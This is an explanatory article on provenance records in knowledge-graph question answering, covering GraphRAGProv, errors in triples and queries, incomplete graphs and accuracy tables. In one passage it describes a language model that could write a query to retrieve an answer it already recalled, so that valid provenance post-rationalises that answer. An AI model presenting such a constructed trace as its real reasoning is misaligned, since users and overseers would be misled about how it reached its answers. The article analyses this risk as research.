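Two routes lead to the answer, and no single deletion removes it, so leave-one-out would give every triple an importance of zero, as with the two redundant paths from "produce" to "market". The provenance record avoids this mistake because it contains both routes. It also lets a reader work out the effect of deleting any combination of triples without rerunning the system.

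The record shows how the database used the facts to produce the answer. A database also matches the exact entities and relations in a triple, whereas the Graph Soft Counter uses only edge types, although anyone can trace its score.

The calculation assumes that the query stays the same. GraphRAGProv's language model receives the graph before it writes the query, so deleting a triple and starting again could produce a different query. The simple rule also applies only to queries that find and combine facts. If a query selects towers with no recorded country, deleting a tower's country triple can add an answer.

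### How often the record was complete

El Amrani and Galárraga tested GraphRAGProv on 400 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, two benchmarks whose questions require facts from more than one passage. They used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to build the graphs and write the queries.

| Stage reached | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 200 | 200 |
| Query ran | 200 | 198 |
| Database returned an answer | 193 | 134 |
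| Complete trace from answer to source text | 193 | 118 |

All 311 complete traces passed the checks on identifiers and text positions, and the answers matched those from running the query without provenance, so the record seems to describe the database's work accurately for these questions. Another 16 MuSiQue questions received an answer but no readable provenance.

The table doesn't show how many answers were correct, and the conditions were unusually easy. The system received only the passages marked as relevant in the benchmark, and the language model had access to the expected answer and the reasoning behind it. Even with this help, the system gave no answer to a third of the MuSiQue questions. El Amrani and Galárraga say the results don't establish how well the system would work on new questions.

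### Errors in the triples and the query

Some of the traces revealed mistakes behind correct answers. One question was which country the director of the film *Meesaya Murukku* is from. The database returned "India", with a link to the word "Indian" in the source, but that word describes the film, not its director. The quotation was real and correctly located, but the triple did not match its meaning.

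Another question was when the publisher of the game *Labyrinth* closed. The database returned the correct year, 1986, using two triples that the text supports. But the query never checked that the company, Acornsoft, had published the game, so the provenance accurately describes a calculation that doesn't answer the question.

A person who knows SPARQL can find this error by reading the query, which is a major advantage over a language model's internal calculations. But neither the query nor the provenance shows why the model wrote the query that way. The model may even have started from the answer. For example, a model that knows the capital of Germany could write a query that looks up the city called Berlin and returns its name. The database would return "Berlin" with valid provenance, but the query would be a post-rationalisation of an answer the model had taken from memory. This risk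 was especially high in El Amrani and Galárraga's test because the model had access to the expected answers.

The user also has to receive all the facts that decided the result. Nasir, Saeed and colleagues (2026) check this separately in *OntoKG-EQ*, a system for analysing financial and public data. For example, an explanation showing that a company outperformed its sector and the market needs the returns of all three. When Nasir and colleagues re-examined 21 earlier financial findings, two explanations lacked necessary trading volumes, and a repair fixed both.

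### What an incomplete graph can establish

When a query returns nothing, there is no provenance to inspect. In one of GraphRAGProv's failures, the graph contained a man's father and the father's date of birth, but it had two identifiers for the father, so the query couldn't connect the two facts and returned no date. In other cases, the fact may be missing from the graph, or the correct answer may be that nothing matches. A system that keeps rewriting its query until the database returns something could answer a different question.

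Li and Song (2026) examine the general problem in *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence*. In their example, the question is when the team with the mascot Lou Seal last won the World Series. The graph includes the fact that Lou Seal is the mascot of the San Francisco Giants but not the fact that they won in 2014. Li and Song prove that no rule based only on such a graph can keep every true claim missing from it and reject every false one.

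The proof compares two possible worlds. In $W_1$, the Giants' last win was in 2014, and in $W_2$ it was not. The system observes the same incomplete graph $R$ in both:

$$O(W_1) = O(W_2) = R.$$

A rule that uses only the question, the graph and the proposed answer gets the same input in both worlds, so it must make the same decision in both. Accepting 2014 is wrong in $W_2$, and rejecting it is wrong in $W_1$. A better search program or a stronger language model can't fix this without further evidence.

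Li and Song conclude that a missing path shows only a lack of support. They suggest that a system that finds no path should search again, verify the claim or decline to answer. Rejecting unsupported claims is reasonable only if the graph is known to be complete for the relevant relation, as an official list of members might be. A supporting path doesn't prove that an answer is true, because the graph may contain errors or outdated facts.

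Nasir and colleagues make the same distinction in their analysis of hospital waiting times in England. Of the 533 providers listed, 91 met a 92% threshold, 441 did not, and one had no data. Their system reports that provider as unavailable. Treating its missing value as zero would have wrongly counted it as below the threshold.

Checking facts against text doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026) studied systems that try to restore triples deleted from Freebase. Among the correct restored triples in their main tests, 76% to 96% had no supporting passage in a collection of 6,040 Wikipedia articles. Of the triples their own system rejected for lack of support, 24% were correct in one test and 50% in another. They required a single passage to support the whole triple, so combining passages might provide support for more of the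 correct ones.

Kang and colleagues also found that when 40% of the important facts were deleted from the graph, no path led to about 30% of the correct CWQ answers given by an earlier system, GoG, even with the facts it had added. The language model must have supplied those answers, and it could have recalled some of the reachable ones too.

### The cost in coverage and accuracy

A system can find a path only if it finds every triple on it. If a question needs three facts and the system finds each with an independent probability of 90%, it will find the whole path $0.9^3 \approx 73\%$ of the time. According to El Amrani and Galárraga, a system called KAG answered from retrieved subgraphs in 33% of cases on the benchmark HotpotQA, 34% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 18% on MuSiQue. KAG retrieves text when reasoning on the graph produces no result.

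*Explore-over-Graph* (El Khatib and Difallah, 2026) compares several designs on a complete version of Freebase and on one missing 40% of the facts on the paths to the answers. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the top answer is correct. In ChatKBQA, a fine-tuned language model writes a query and the database runs it.

| System | Source of the final answer | WebQSP, complete | WebQSP, incomplete | CWQ, complete | CWQ, incomplete |
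|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatKBQA | Database query | 78.1 | 49.5 | 76.5 | 39.3 |
| RoG | Language model with paths | 88.6 | 78.2 | 66.1 | 54.2 |
| ToG with GPT-5.5 | Language model with paths | 86.2 | 78.6 | 78.0 | 74.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | Memory only | 79.1 | 79.1 | 74.0 | 74.0 |

Running a query on a complete graph doesn't always reduce accuracy. ChatKBQA does worse than RoG on WebQSP but about ten points better on CWQ, where questions more often combine several conditions. When facts are missing from the graph, ChatKBQA loses 29 points on WebQSP and 37 on CWQ, while RoG loses 10 and 12.

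ChatKBQA loses more because the graph determines its answers, and a database can't return a fact it doesn't have. RoG may be more robust partly because its language model supplies missing facts from memory, and in those cases its paths can't fully explain its answers. On CWQ, ToG with the incomplete graph scores only 0.1 points higher than GPT-5.5 alone, which shows how much a current model can do without a graph.

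The figures for ChatKBQA and RoG come from a 2024 paper, and both systems use much older language models than GPT-5.5. A current model might write better queries, but the database still couldn't return facts it doesn't contain. *GenSPARQL* (2026) lets a query call a language model for values that the graph lacks. That should increase coverage, but an explanation would then have to identify which values came from the graph and which the model generated.
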